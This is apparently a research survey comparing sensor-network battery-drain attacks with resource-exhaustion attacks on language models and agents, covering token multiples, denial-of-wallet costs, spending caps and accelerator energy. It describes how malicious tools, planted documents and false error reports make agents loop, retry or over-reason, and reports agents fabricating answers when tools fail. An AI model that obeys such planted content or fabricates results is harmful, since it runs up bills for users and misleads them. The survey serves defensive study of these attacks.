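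A multiple depends on its baseline, so even two studies that used the same measure could get different multiples. In Dong and Lu's test of the mildest version of their attack, Gemini and Claude had nearly the same multiple, 4.3 and 4.2. But the attack added about 44,000 input tokens for Gemini and 196,000 for Claude, because an ordinary request to Claude already used far more input. A customer paying per token would therefore see a much larger increase in use with Claude.

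Researchers could remove some of these differences by reporting token counts with and without the attack, separately for input and output, and the limit at which they stopped each run. They could also score a harmless session with the same measure. In the bug search, the harmless session scores 115 relative to its own first call, and the attacked session scores 430 relative to its own. The second score is 3.7 times the first, the same increase found by comparing the two sessions' input directly.

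## Which IoT categories have a counterpart in models and agents?

No paper published by early December 2026 appears to map RPL attacks onto attacks on language models or agents. Researchers have connected the two fields only in general terms. *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) mentions attacks that drain the batteries of mobile devices and sensors as background. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists battery-powered sensors among the possible victims of attacks that slow down neural networks, but mostly compares these attacks with denial of service on ordinary networks. The pairings in the table below are therefore a new interpretation that the studies named there do not make themselves.

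The verdicts compare only causes, not cost, hardware or defences. A match is close if the attacker sends the same kind of signal, an honest component responds to it by the same kind of rule, and that response creates the extra work. A match is partial if one of these steps is missing or works differently.

| IoT attack | Nearest published attack on a model or agent | What they share | What differs | Verdict |
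| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flooding | Streams of requests to a model, as in ThinkTrap | Each request is valid, and an honest component answers it | Requests to a model vary far more in the work they cause | Close |
| Routing table overload | Filling a server's cache (Gu and colleagues) or an agent's disk (Luo and colleagues) | The attacker's entries leave no room for honest ones | Cache entries come from real work and disappear when the request ends | Partial |
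| Routing loops | Tools that lead an agent back to an earlier call (Lee and colleagues) | Each step looks valid on its own | The agent's conversation grows with every lap; a packet does not | Close |
| Stretched routes | Longer tool chains (Zhou and Zheng's group) and longer reasoning (OverThink) | The result is the same but takes more work | Longer reasoning brings in no additional components | Close for tool chains, partial for reasoning |
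| Repair after false inconsistencies | Retries after reported errors (Dong and Lu) | A misleading report of a fault starts an honest recovery | RPL repair spreads to neighbours; a retry stays in one session | Close |
| Dropped packets | No attack, only tests of faulty tools | A loss causes extra work only if something reacts to it | Nobody causes the faults in order to waste resources | Partial |
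| False version number | None found | – | – | None found |
| Denial of sleep | None found | – | – | None found |

### Requests and storage

Stajano and Anderson's thermometer responds to any request for the temperature, and a model service responds to any customer within its limits. An attacker can exhaust either one with requests that differ from legitimate ones only in their purpose. Shumailov and colleagues point out that some kinds of ordinary photograph take more energy to classify than others, so an attacker could waste energy by sending many of those, without making special inputs. Their attacks affected image models much less than language models, however.

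The number of requests is a weaker measure of harm for a model than for a sensor network. In Pu and Groves's packet flood, every packet on a given path used the same energy, whereas one request to a model can use many times as much as another. MITRE's *Resource-Intensive Queries*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, distinguishes a flood of queries from a small number of resource-heavy ones, which it warns may be harder to detect. A solicitation flood is also a weaker match, because a request to a single model does not trigger other models the way a solicitation triggers neighbouring nodes.

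Routing table overload is harder to match. Like a router's table, a model server's KV cache has limited room. Gu and colleagues describe Fill and Squeeze, an attack that fills this cache so that other users' requests have to wait or the server keeps interrupting them. Users waited 20 to 280 times as long for the first token, and the attack did more damage than lengthening outputs alone.

But unlike false routes, which describe paths that do not exist, the cache holds results that the server computed. The cache also empties as requests end. One agent tested by Luo and colleagues is more like a router in this respect, because the files it downloaded stayed on the disk after each session.

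An agent's context window can fill up too, but it belongs to a single conversation, so an attacker who fills it crowds out only that user's earlier text. Dong and Lu point out that OpenClaw puts the instructions for every enabled skill into the prompt at every call, whether or not the task needs them. An unused skill therefore takes up space in the prompt, much as a route to a nonexistent node takes up space in a routing table.

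### Paths that loop or grow

In a routing loop, each node forwards the packet to a neighbour that seems to be a valid next hop. In the tool loops that Lee and colleagues built, each call also looked normal, and the loop was visible only in the whole series of calls.

An RPL node can detect a loop by comparing the rank in a packet with its own. Tool calls carry no such number, and although software can count an agent's steps, the count does not show whether the agent is closer to finishing its task.

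A packet that travels around a loop ten times uses about ten times as much energy as one that travels around it once. An agent in a loop usually uses more computation on each pass than on the last, because it rereads the earlier results.

The OverServe attack by Yu and colleagues is a less exact match for an RPL loop, which usually starts with a false rank. The attacker needed only a condition that stayed unmet, not a false statement.

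For stretched routes, the two fields define an attack in almost the same way. Vasserman and Hopper, as described earlier, compare a message with an honest one of the same size. Gu and colleagues use the term "intermediate-work amplification" for an input that causes much more internal work than an ordinary input of the same visible size, sent with the same settings. Both definitions exclude floods, and Gu and colleagues also exclude oversized inputs and naturally hard questions.

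The malicious tool server built by Zhou and Zheng's group closely matches a stretched route, if an agent finishing its task corresponds to a packet reaching its destination. Most agents still solved the task, but through calls they would not otherwise have made, just as a packet on a stretched route reaches its destination through extra nodes. OverThink also leaves the answer mostly unchanged, but its extra work happens inside one model, which is more like a node taking longer to process a packet than a packet visiting more nodes.

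Gu and colleagues describe an even closer match, AESOP, which attacks systems where one model's output determines which other models run next. By steering inputs onto a path that requires more computation, AESOP increased the number of arithmetic operations by up to 2,407 times. Attacking only the most vulnerable model in the same system increased it by 117 times.

These matches have little to do with RPL itself, since Vasserman and Hopper consider most RPL traffic immune to their attacks. The nearest entry in the RPL taxonomy is the worst parent attack, which researchers define differently. Mayzaud and colleagues describe a router that sends its own traffic through its worst parent. In *Towards Intrusion Detection Systems for RPL-based IoT Networks using Foundation Models* (2026), the malicious node manipulates ranks so that its neighbours choose poor routes. Only the node that manipulates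 ranks resembles a tool that misleads an agent.

### Recovery from reported faults

RPL's repair rules let an attacker make honest nodes work while sending little itself. In a local repair attack, the malicious node keeps triggering repairs that the network does not need. In Dong and Lu's attack on OpenClaw, the malicious skill falsely reports a fault in the agent's last step, and the agent repeats the step. Both attacks exploit behaviour that is useful when the fault is real.

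Dong and Lu measured these retries together with the other parts of their attack, so their figures do not show how much the retries added. *CARI* (2026) gives more direct evidence from programming agents that received failure reports from a malicious source. In the runs where the attack succeeded, the agents used about 2,004 times as many tokens overall. The test software set no limit on steps, and the agents retried exactly as often as the attacker specified, so the attacker largely determined that factor.

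The 2,004-fold increase also excludes the runs in which an agent refused to go along with the attack. A correctly programmed RPL node cannot refuse, because it has to reset its trickle timer after certain messages. But that timer also limits how often the node can transmit, however many false messages arrive. The *CARI* tests imposed no similar limit on the agents.

GateDrain, described by Gu and colleagues, may be the closest published match to the trickle timer, though it applies to a different kind of system. It targets devices that run a small model themselves and send an input to a larger model in the cloud only when the small model's confidence in its answer is low. The attack makes ordinary inputs look uncertain, which in one test raised the share sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 99.9% without any additional requests from the attacker. In a case study of a service running near capacity,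 the 99th-percentile response time for ordinary users' requests rose more than tenfold.

The trickle timer and this kind of device both save resources by limiting transmissions while nothing seems wrong. A false sign of disagreement makes an RPL node transmit more often, and a false sign of uncertainty makes the device do the same. However, GateDrain's effect does not spread as an RPL repair does, because one device's uncertainty does not make its neighbours uncertain.

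Agents also waste resources on recovery when nobody is attacking them. *ChromaFlow* (2026) found that retries help when a fault is temporary but waste the budget when it is permanent, such as a missing file. A faulty component and a malicious one can leave the same traces, so an operator who sees many retries may not be able to tell whether a fault or an attack caused them. Operators of RPL networks have the same difficulty with repairs.

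### Losses and responses to them

Forwarding attacks drain batteries only when a device reacts to the lost packets, and tests of faulty tools suggest that the same condition applies to agents. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), some tools returned damaged data but reported success. The agent had no visible failure to prompt a retry, so the fault could make its answer worse without adding any work.

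When a tool visibly kept failing, agents that retried at most once made up an answer in 20.7% of runs. Those that retried three or more times did so in 7.0% and openly reported the failure in 82.2%. Retrying used more resources but was associated with more honest reporting, possibly because an agent that retries has detected that something is wrong. A LoRaWAN device that expects an acknowledgement has no choice between retrying and making up an answer.

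The parallel is closer when an agent can't tell whether an action failed. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) studied tools that may have completed an action even though the agent received an error. Agents that simply retried often repeated actions that had already succeeded. Similarly, the smart lighting device described earlier kept resending data that the server had already received.

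These studies tested reliability. No published attack seems to withhold or damage tool results to make an agent use more resources, so the "partial" verdict is based on accidental faults.

### Version numbers and sleep

In a version number attack on RPL, a whole group of devices copies a false version number and rebuilds its connections. No published attack on agents works this way. The instruction in CORBA spreads from agent to agent, and Gu and colleagues describe Mobius Injection, in which one piece of text makes agents keep calling one another and raises the number of calls by up to 51 times. Both would be partial matches if spread alone defined a version number attack, but they are more like a command that spreads than a false report about the state of the network.

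No published attack keeps an agent or a model from sleeping either. Dong and Lu note that a scheduled task could start a malicious skill when no user is present, which would multiply the cost. But they disabled scheduled tasks during their tests to avoid high bills.

Some attacks on neural networks drain batteries by increasing the work required for each input, rather than by disrupting a sleep schedule. *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI* (Hasan, Zangoti and colleagues, 2025) showed that such attacks can increase the energy use of models for wearable sensors. Gu and colleagues reported that, in tests of machine translation on a mobile device, crafted sentences drained over 30 times as much of the battery as normal ones.

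*Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* estimates a much smaller drain for a low-power chip that classifies one gesture per second. The attack would add about 70 joules a day, or an average of 0.8 milliwatts. A Tmote Sky node uses about that much in total when its radio is on 1% of the time, so the same drain would roughly halve its battery life.

### Direct and indirect attacks

Mayzaud and colleagues distinguish direct from indirect attacks by which node produces the load. Taken literally, this would make almost every attack on a model indirect, so the distinction would hardly separate one such attack from another. In a radio flood, the attacker's packets are themselves part of the load, because every radio in range has to receive them. A prompt, however, is usually short and takes little work to read, and the model, an honest component, does nearly all of the work.

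The distinction becomes useful again if it depends on who sends the request that sets off the work:

| Attack | Who sends the request | What the attacker controls | Direct or indirect | Inside or outside |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ThinkTrap | The attacker | Their own prompts | Direct | Outside, with a customer's access |
| OverThink | An innocent user | A web page or document | Indirect | Outside |
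| Malicious tool server (Zhou and Zheng's group) | An innocent user | An admitted tool server | Indirect | Inside |
| OverServe (Yu and colleagues) | The attacker | A request and an added tool | Direct, but the tool prolongs the work | Both |

A user's own costly query is then a direct attack, and a tool that makes someone else's agent run up a bill is an indirect one. Direct attacks can be simple. In *NaturalSloth*, Chen, Li and colleagues made models generate far too much text using only ordinary-looking instructions that set an impractical and meaningless task.

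OverServe remains hard to classify because the attacker both sends the request and supplies the tool that keeps the agent busy. Flooding is similarly hard to classify in RPL. In both fields, a record of who sent the request and which components did the extra work would be more informative than a single label.

### Inside and outside

An insider in an RPL network is a node that has already joined, so its neighbours act on the rank it advertises. A tool server that an agent has admitted is in a similar position. Zhang and Xia's group assume an attacker who controls only the text that such a tool returns and can't access the victim's passwords or files. Admitting the tool settles whether the agent may call it, but not how much of its output the agent should keep and reread, just as letting a node join an RPL network doesn't settle whether its rank is true.

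Users don't fit the division between outside and inside as well. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) roughly follows it by separating denial of service by malicious users from denial of service through collaboration among agents. But a commercial model service has usually given its users accounts and agreed to do work for them, whereas an outsider who floods an RPL network has no such agreement with the network's owner.

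OverThink's attacker fits the distinction between insiders and outsiders even less well. The attacker needs no account and supplies no tool, but their text reaches the model along with the user's question. An RPL network that uses keys can reject control messages from outsiders, but a language model has no equally reliable way to separate text it should act on from text it should only read. An outsider can therefore sometimes influence the model as much as an insider could.

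Gu and colleagues use seven delivery channels instead: altered inputs, objects placed in front of a sensor, prompts, retrieved documents or tool content, messages between agents or vehicles, training data, and tampering with a model's weights or hardware. They record the channel separately from the bottleneck, which is the part of the computation that uses more resources under attack. For example, an attacker can lengthen a model's output through a prompt, a document, poisoned training data or a few changed bits in its weights. The bottleneck is the same each time, but an operator would have to look for the cause in different places. The RPL taxonomy's division into insiders and outsiders would put the prompt and the document in the same category.

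### Is the shared pattern too general?

Much of what the matched attacks have in common also appears in older attacks on ordinary computers. Gu and colleagues describe attacks that slow down models as a special case of algorithmic complexity attacks, in which a small, valid input makes a program take its slowest path. Their closest classical example is an attack on a hash table, a structure that stores items in numbered slots so that a program can find them quickly. If an attacker supplies *N* items that all belong in the same slot, the program may have to compare each new item with all the earlier ones, which takes

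*N*(*N* − 1)/2

comparisons. For 10,000 items, that is about 50 million, whereas well-spread items would need something like 10,000. The same expression appears in the formula for an agent's input, where it counts how many times the model rereads earlier tool results. Nobody needs to know about RPL to predict that doubling the number of steps will more than quadruple this part of the bill.

Attacks on storage have an older counterpart too. Vasserman and Hopper mention the SYN flood, in which an attacker opens many connections to a server and never completes them. The server reserves memory for each one until it runs out. A cache full of unfinished responses resembles the server's full memory at least as much as it resembles a full routing table.

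Researchers who study attacks on models generally draw on this older work. *ReasoningBomb* (2026) compares prompts that cause long reasoning with classical network attacks, because in both a small input produces a large output. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) treats resource-intensive prompts as a form of web denial of service in which each request does more damage. Zhang and Xia's group took their amplification factor from research on network attacks and the term "denial of wallet" from research on cloud computing.

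Martin and colleagues' classification of battery attacks on handheld computers is simpler than the 2016 RPL taxonomy, and it fits models without reference to routes or ranks. A query that takes a lot of computation corresponds to a service request attack, and a problem planted in the model's input corresponds to an attack that starts a power-hungry but harmless operation. Poisoned training data, which has no place in the RPL taxonomy, corresponds to an attack that alters the device's programs.

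The sensor-network literature does help with measuring an attack's effect, a problem that the comparison with ordinary networks makes worse. *ReasoningBomb* reports outputs 286.7 times as long as the attacker's prompts, but Gu and colleagues point out that the model generated only six to seven times as many tokens as it did for ordinary queries. A 20-token question with a 400-token answer has a ratio of 20 without any attacker. Vasserman and Hopper rejected this kind of ratio in 2013 for the same reason. They compared attacks with honest traffic instead, which works equally well for models.

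Nguyen, Lin and Hwang also describe a sensor-network precedent for attacks on security checks, in which devices keep checking worthless messages. *From Shield to Target* (2026) presents a similar attack on guardrails, the separate models that check what an agent reads or does. Gu and colleagues report that the attack made guardrails use 13 to 63 times as many tokens. A single document could also hold up other agents that shared the same guardrail. Here too, the useful precedent comes from general IoT research rather than the RPL taxonomy.

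Attacks on recovery show most clearly what RPL adds to the comparison. The hash table attack needs an input that takes a lot of computation to process. A false error report can create extra work even when the report and each retry take little computation, because the agent keeps starting again. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that some attacks on agents may fall outside their definition of intermediate-work amplification, which compares inputs of matched size. In the *CARI* tests, halving the number of failures that the attacker specified also halved the number of retries, with the task and the agent unchanged. The extra work therefore depended on how often the agent had to recover, just as an RPL node's extra work depends on how often false signals reset its timer.

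## What changes when the victim has a bill instead of a battery?

A false error report can send an agent back to work, much as a false inconsistency sends an RPL node into repair. The node loses stored energy that it may never get back, whereas the agent's owner loses money and the model server loses computing time, though more becomes available every second. These differences affect how long an attack must last to do harm and whether the harm continues after the attack ends.

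### Draining and refilling

A battery holds a fixed amount of energy, so every joule an attack drains brings the node closer to failure, however slow the attack. Vasserman and Hopper call emptying batteries the most permanent form of denial of service, and for most of their analysis they assume an exhausted node never works again.

They also briefly consider nodes that recharge in the field. An attack can drain such a node only if it uses up energy at least as fast as the node recharges. If the battery holds energy *C*, the node draws power *P* under attack and the charger supplies power *R*, then as long as *P* is greater than *R*

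lifetime = *C* / (*P* − *R*)

and otherwise the battery never runs out.

A Tmote Sky whose radio is on 1% of the time draws about 0.76 milliwatts. The solicitation flood that Smith and colleagues simulated multiplied power use by 2.7, which would raise this node's draw to 2.1 milliwatts. A solar panel supplying an average of 3 milliwatts would cover that, so the battery would last indefinitely. Their packet flood, at 4.9 times normal power, would empty a 9 watt-hour battery in about 520 days with the panel and 100 days without it. False version numbers, at 11.5 times, would empty it in 65 days with the panel and 43 without. The ratios come from a different network, so these lifetimes are only illustrative, but they show that recharging can fully offset a weak attack and barely delay a strong one.

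Vasserman and Hopper doubt that recharging would protect a whole network. A malicious node can drain several honest nodes at once, even if its charger is no better than theirs, because its packets make many nodes work.

An accelerator in a data centre resembles a node with a solar panel and no battery. It can do a certain amount of computing each second, and it can't save unused capacity for later. An attack that fits within the spare capacity delays nobody. A larger one makes requests wait, but once it stops, the server clears the queue and works as before. A slow attack that would eventually drain a sensor node's battery may therefore have no effect on a server's other users, however long it lasts.

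A budget is a stock of money that its owner can refill. An account that is billed afterwards and has no cap has no stock to empty, so the debt grows until somebody notices. In that respect a bill can be worse than a battery, which limits the loss to the energy it holds.

| Resource | When an attack exhausts it | What the victim loses | How it recovers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary battery | Always, given enough time | The node | Somebody replaces the battery |
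| Rechargeable battery | If the drain exceeds the charging | The node, while the drain continues | It recharges after the attack |
| Accelerator time | While demand exceeds capacity | Speed, or some requests | The queue clears after the attack |
| Capped budget | When spending reaches the cap | Money up to the cap, then service | The owner adds money or a new billing period starts |
| Uncapped account | Never | Money, without a fixed limit | It doesn't, unless the provider waives the charge |

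### Denial of wallet

The name for an attack on a victim's bill comes from serverless computing, where a developer uploads small programs, called functions, and a cloud company runs them whenever an event such as a web request triggers them. The developer pays only for the time the functions run, instead of renting a machine. A flood of requests overloads an ordinary server, but on a serverless platform the cloud company starts more copies of the function, so the service keeps working and the developer pays for the extra running time.

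*Denial of Wallet* (Kelly, Glavin and Barrett, 2021) defines the attack as the deliberate, continual, large-scale triggering of functions that exhausts the victim's finances. The attacker can increase the number of calls, the running time of each call or the other resources it uses. At the time, platforms charged for running time in steps of 100 milliseconds and usually stopped a function after five minutes at most, so a call that normally took 100 milliseconds could cost up to 3,000 times as much. A language model's output limit similarly caps how much an attacker can increase the cost of a call.

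Kelly and colleagues point out that a denial-of-wallet attack need not use up all the victim's resources at once. An attacker who wants to overload a server has to exceed its capacity at a particular moment, whereas charges from different weeks add to the same total. In this respect, denial of wallet is closer to draining a battery than to flooding a network. *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures* (2025) notes that such attacks often leave performance unaffected, which makes them hard to detect with conventional monitoring.

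Kelly's group also describes a harm that doesn't apply to sensor nodes. A young company may mistake the false usage for real growth and borrow or invest based on it. When the attack stops, the company has debts that revenue from its real customers can't cover.

The 2021 definition requires a large number of calls. Zhang and Xia's group uses a wider one that covers any attack in which someone cheaply triggers work that the victim pays for. The wider definition suits language models better because a single request can lead to a long series of charges.

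### The price of a token

How much an attack costs depends on which tokens it adds. Anthropic's *Pricing* listed these rates in autumn 2026, in dollars per million tokens:

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | Cached tokens for the price of one output token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 10.00 | 0.25 | 50.00 | 200 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 0.20 | 20.00 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 10.00 | 50 |
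| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 5.00 | 50 |

Storing text in the cache costs 1.25 times the input price for five minutes and twice the input price for an hour.

An attack that adds fewer tokens can therefore cost more. The malicious tool server built by Zhou and Zheng's group made one model write about 90,000 output tokens per request, which would cost $1.80 at Opus 5.5's rates. Dong and Lu's strongest attack on Gemini added about 205,000 input tokens, which would cost about 14 cents if nine tenths of them came from the cache.

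Caching also reduces the multiple. The harmless bug search described earlier, with 20 calls and 230,000 input tokens, would cost 92 cents in input on Opus 5.5 without caching. If an attacker doubled both the number of calls and the length of the tool results, the input would cost $6.56, or 7.1 times as much. With caching, the costs are 15 and 71 cents, and the multiple falls to 4.8. This calculation assumes that every token is written to the five-minute cache once and is read from it after that.

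Some charges do not depend on tokens. Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 web searches, and the search results count as input in later turns. It also charges 8 cents an hour for agents on its managed service, but only while they are working, not while they wait for a user's next message. A sensor's radio, in contrast, drains the battery even while it waits. Keeping an agent awake costs its owner little unless the agent also does something, which may help explain why denial of sleep has no published counterpart among attacks on agents.

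### Four ways to pay

To limit an attack's cost, operators can cap the number of requests or tokens in a given time (a rate limit), the length of each response (an output limit), or the total bill (a spending cap). These limits change who loses what, and so does automatic scaling, which adds machines when demand rises.

| Arrangement | Who bears the loss | Rate limit | Output limit | Spending cap | Automatic scaling |
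| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Metered API | The account holder | Slows the spending | Bounds the output cost of each call | Bounds the total, then stops the service | Lets the bill grow with demand |
| Flat subscription | The seller, and the user once any allowance runs out | Makes the user wait | Cuts long answers short | Limits the seller's loss | Keeps the service fast at the seller's expense |
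| Free tier | The provider | Slows the loss from each account | Bounds the output cost of each call | Ends the free service for that account | Lets the provider's costs grow |
| Self-hosted model | The operator, mainly through slower service | Leaves capacity for other users | Frees memory sooner | Does little on hardware the operator owns | Turns the slowdown into a bill |

An attacker who calls a metered API from their own account pays the bill. To make a victim pay, the attacker has to go through the victim's application, place text or a tool where the victim's agent will use it, or steal the victim's credentials.

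A rate limit that looks strict can still allow a large bill. If an application accepts ten requests a minute and every response reaches a limit of 16,384 tokens, output on Opus 5.5 would cost $3.28 a minute, or about $4,700 a day. A limit on requests suits a sensor network better, because the work per packet varies much less. Anthropic's three standard rate-limit tiers, Start, Build and Scale, allow progressively more use. A growing customer needs the higher limits, but they also raise the maximum hourly cost of an attack.

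Prepaid credit works as a spending cap, because an account with no credit left cannot buy more tokens. Customers who use Anthropic's own platform through Amazon's or Microsoft's marketplace pay by monthly invoice and cannot prepay, so they need a separate cap. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) describes budget controls on Amazon's Bedrock service that automatically cut off access when spending passes a threshold. Khan also warns that an output limit may not cover hidden reasoning tokens. Customers who rely on such a limit should therefore check which tokens the provider counts.

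Under a flat subscription, the seller bears the extra cost. An attacker who subscribes can make the seller spend more than the fee, but only up to the plan's allowance. A document planted in someone else's conversation uses up that user's allowance. The user isn't billed for the extra tokens but has to wait for the allowance to reset.

An attacker using a free tier pays nothing. Anthropic gives new API users a small amount of free credit, which limits the loss from each account but not from a large number of accounts. If anyone can register, a per-account limit caps the total loss only when creating accounts takes some effort. Kelly and colleagues make a similar point about serverless functions, where access controls are weak if credentials are easy to get.

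If an operator has a fixed number of accelerators, an attack can slow or stop the service but can't make the operator buy another machine. Automatic scaling removes this protection. If the operator limits the number of machines, an attack that reaches the limit slows the service again.

### How a cap changes the attack

The most expensive session that Zhang and Xia's group reported cost only $3.40, even though their highest ratio was 14,293. These two figures may come from different sessions, because only 78 of the study's 256 sessions used models with a listed price. Of those 78, the 69 attacked sessions cost 82 cents on average, and 51 of them cost more than 10 cents. The nine harmless sessions averaged 1.4 cents, and the most expensive cost 2.5 cents.

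One such attack would hardly trouble a company, so the harm depends on how often it happens. The next table shows what 1,000 sessions would cost with no cap and with a cap of 10 cents per session:

| 1,000 sessions like | Cost without a cap | Cost with a $0.10 cap | Sessions that pass $0.10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The most expensive harmless one | $25 | $25 | None |
| The average of the attacked ones | $820 | No more than about $130 | About 740 |
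| The most expensive attacked one | $3,404 | About $100 to $130 | All |

The capped totals can exceed $100 because the cap stops only the calls after the one that crosses it. In the group's constructed tests, a session's cost reached 10.5 cents with all of their limits active and 12.7 cents when they switched off the limit that usually acted first. A single expensive call could exceed the cap by more.

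For the most expensive attack, the cap saves about $3,300 but cuts 1,000 tasks short, so an attack on the company's money becomes an attack on the availability of its service. If the agent would still finish each task under attack, and a finished task is worth more than $3.30 to the company, the company might do better to let the sessions run.

Kelly and colleagues described the same tradeoff in serverless computing, where time limits and throttling shift an attack from the victim's finances to its resources. Zhang and Xia's group reach a similar conclusion about agents. A finite budget limits the cost of an attack, but the attack can then use up the money before the agent finishes its work.

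A cap can also stop legitimate work. The group ran 24 long, legitimate tasks with one of Mistral's models and a fixed cap of 10 cents, four times the cost of the most expensive harmless session in the earlier comparison. The agent completed 13 tasks correctly, and the cap interrupted nine. Under a rule that released a little more money after verified progress, it completed 22, at an average cost of 11.3 cents instead of 9.9. The cost of the earlier harmless sessions was a poor guide to how much money longer tasks would need.

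These caps applied to single sessions. When a cap covers a whole account, every user loses the service once the shared budget runs out. Suppose a company sets a monthly cap of $1,000 and its ordinary sessions cost 1.4 cents each. The budget would pay for about 71,000 ordinary sessions, but only 294 sessions like the most expensive attack, each of which costs as much as about 240 ordinary ones. With an additional cap of 10 cents per session, emptying the account would take nearly 10,000 attacked sessions, or somewhat fewer if many of them overshot the cap.

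The account cap therefore works much like a battery. An attack can exhaust it, and the effects then reach people who had no contact with the attacker, as happens when a relay near the root of a sensor network fails. Recovery is different because the account owner can raise the cap within minutes, without visiting a site. But Vasserman and Hopper's remark about recharging applies to money too. If the attack is still running, it drains the new money as well, so the owner has to stop the attack or keep adding money faster than the attack spends it.

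### Accidents, theft and attacks

In 2021, Kelly and colleagues knew of no publicly recorded denial-of-wallet attack. The attack costs given above come from researchers who attacked their own accounts, and the best-documented losses outside the laboratory are accidents.

Khan collected 63 confirmed cases in which users' agents spent more than intended, from public GitHub reports between 2023 and April 2026. The cases cover 21 projects for building or running agents. One user lost about $2,150, the largest loss Khan found. Another spent $235 in four days on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, because a fault made it repeatedly compress its own conversation history. The $2,150 loss is about 630 times the cost of Zhang and Xia's most expensive session, so a fault that nobody notices can cost far more than an efficient attack that ends after one session.

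Khan attributes these overruns to faulty or missing controls, not to attackers. The catalogue also includes 47 reports that are not confirmed overruns, such as requests for a budget feature. Of all 110 reports, 27 concern repeated retries, which is the largest group, 22 involve costs that users could not see properly, and 13 involve conversations that kept growing. In one case, a component that monitored an agent sent up to 2 million tokens to a model in a single call. The groups are a rough guide, because a second person who sorted the reports agreed with Khan only moderately.

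Developers often fixed these faults within a day or two of a report, but Khan found no case where anyone prevented an overrun before a user had paid for it.

Khan chose the projects partly because people had complained about costs, so the catalogue shows that overruns recur but not how common they are. As a check, Khan examined 20 popular agent projects without looking for complaints first, and found reports of possible overruns in 12. Only one person classified those reports. The reports also don't show what share of users was affected, since a popular project can have thousands of users and only one report.

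Stolen credentials belong in a separate class. Someone who uses a stolen key to a model gets the model's answers, and the victim's bill may be only a side effect, as drained batteries often are when someone jams a radio channel. The attack needs no amplification, because every request can be ordinary. None of Khan's eight groups covers stolen credentials. The nearest entry in the 2016 RPL taxonomy is a node that uses another node's identity, which Mayzaud and colleagues list under traffic rather than resources.

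The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, groups all of these problems under the heading *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*. The entry describes applications that let users run a model excessively and without control. It lists financial loss, denial of service and model theft among the possible results. An attacker can copy a model by collecting enough of its answers.

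OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its list of the ten most serious risks on 3 August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that unbounded consumption rose from tenth place to sixth, and relates the rise to the resources and costs involved. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security company Invicti, attributes it to a change of emphasis from denial of service to unequal costs. An attacker can now set off very expensive computation for almost nothing, and OWASP names crafted prompts, stolen credentials and manipulated workflows as ways to do so. In the new entry, OWASP also treats request limits as insufficient by themselves, for the reason illustrated by the $4,700-a-day example.

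The higher rank is weak evidence that attacks have become more common. OWASP says it tested its experts' views against thousands of real incidents, but Invicti explains that the experts' vote still counts for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. The incidents come from 7,714 records in public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. A risk can also rise because others fall, as five did in this edition.

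The rank also doesn't separate attacks from accidents. OWASP's definition depends on whether an application leaves consumption uncontrolled, and if it does, both a malicious tool and a faulty retry loop can cause excessive use. The invoice shows the same charges in either case, so the owner has to check who sent the requests and what made the agent continue to tell which occurred.

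## How does the hardware change what an attack uses up?

Two attacks that add the same charge to an invoice can use very different amounts of electricity. A provider charges for tokens, but an accelerator draws power for as long as it runs, whether it is handling a hundred requests, one or none. Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, measured this mismatch on two data-centre accelerators, the H100 and the H200. They write the energy used by a batch of requests, each with an answer of *N* tokens, as

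*E*(*N*) = *E*<sub>fixed</sub> + *N* · *E*<sub>step</sub>

where *E*<sub>fixed</sub> is the energy for reading the prompts and setting up, and *E*<sub>step</sub> is the energy for generating one more token for every request in the batch. The charge for output is simply proportional to *N*, so price and energy come apart when the fixed part is large. They also come apart when answers are very long, because the model rereads a larger KV cache at each step and *E*<sub>step</sub> grows.

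### Power without work

A sensor node uses almost no power while it sleeps, but an accelerator that holds a model ready for the next request uses a great deal. In *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) recorded the power of 756 accelerators in a university cluster every second for 31 days. One type of accelerator, the L40S, drew about 35 watts with no program loaded and about 110 watts with a program loaded but doing almost nothing. In a separate test, power was still high after 34 minutes of inactivity.

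Accelerators that served live requests at the university spent 61% of their running time in this loaded but inactive state, which accounted for 48% of their energy. Lei and colleagues also replayed traffic patterns from commercial services on L40S accelerators. Inactive periods accounted for 7% to 65% of the energy in those tests, depending on how far apart the requests were and how long each took.

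A busy accelerator doesn't draw many times more power than an idle one. *The 1/W Law* (2026) uses a power model fitted to measurements and estimates that an H100 draws about 300 watts when idle and 600 watts under heavy load. An attack that keeps an otherwise idle H100 busy all day would therefore roughly double its electricity use, while keeping a mostly sleeping Tmote Sky awake can multiply its power draw by about 86. In this respect, the H100 is more like the simulated nodes whose radios were almost always on before the attack began.

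Operators who save energy by concentrating traffic on fewer accelerators could lose more to an attack. When Lei and colleagues directed the traffic for eight accelerators to only some of them, total energy fell to 56% of its former level, although the 95th-percentile response time rose by 80% to 93%. An accelerator with no program loaded is the closest thing a data centre has to a sleeping node. If long outputs forced the operator to load a model onto it again, its power draw would at least triple. The attack studies described so far did not measure this effect.

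### How requests share energy and memory

Batching spreads an accelerator's power draw over many requests. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured 46 models on H100 and B200 accelerators, running the language models on vLLM, a common serving program. Larger batches cut the energy per token by a factor of three to five.

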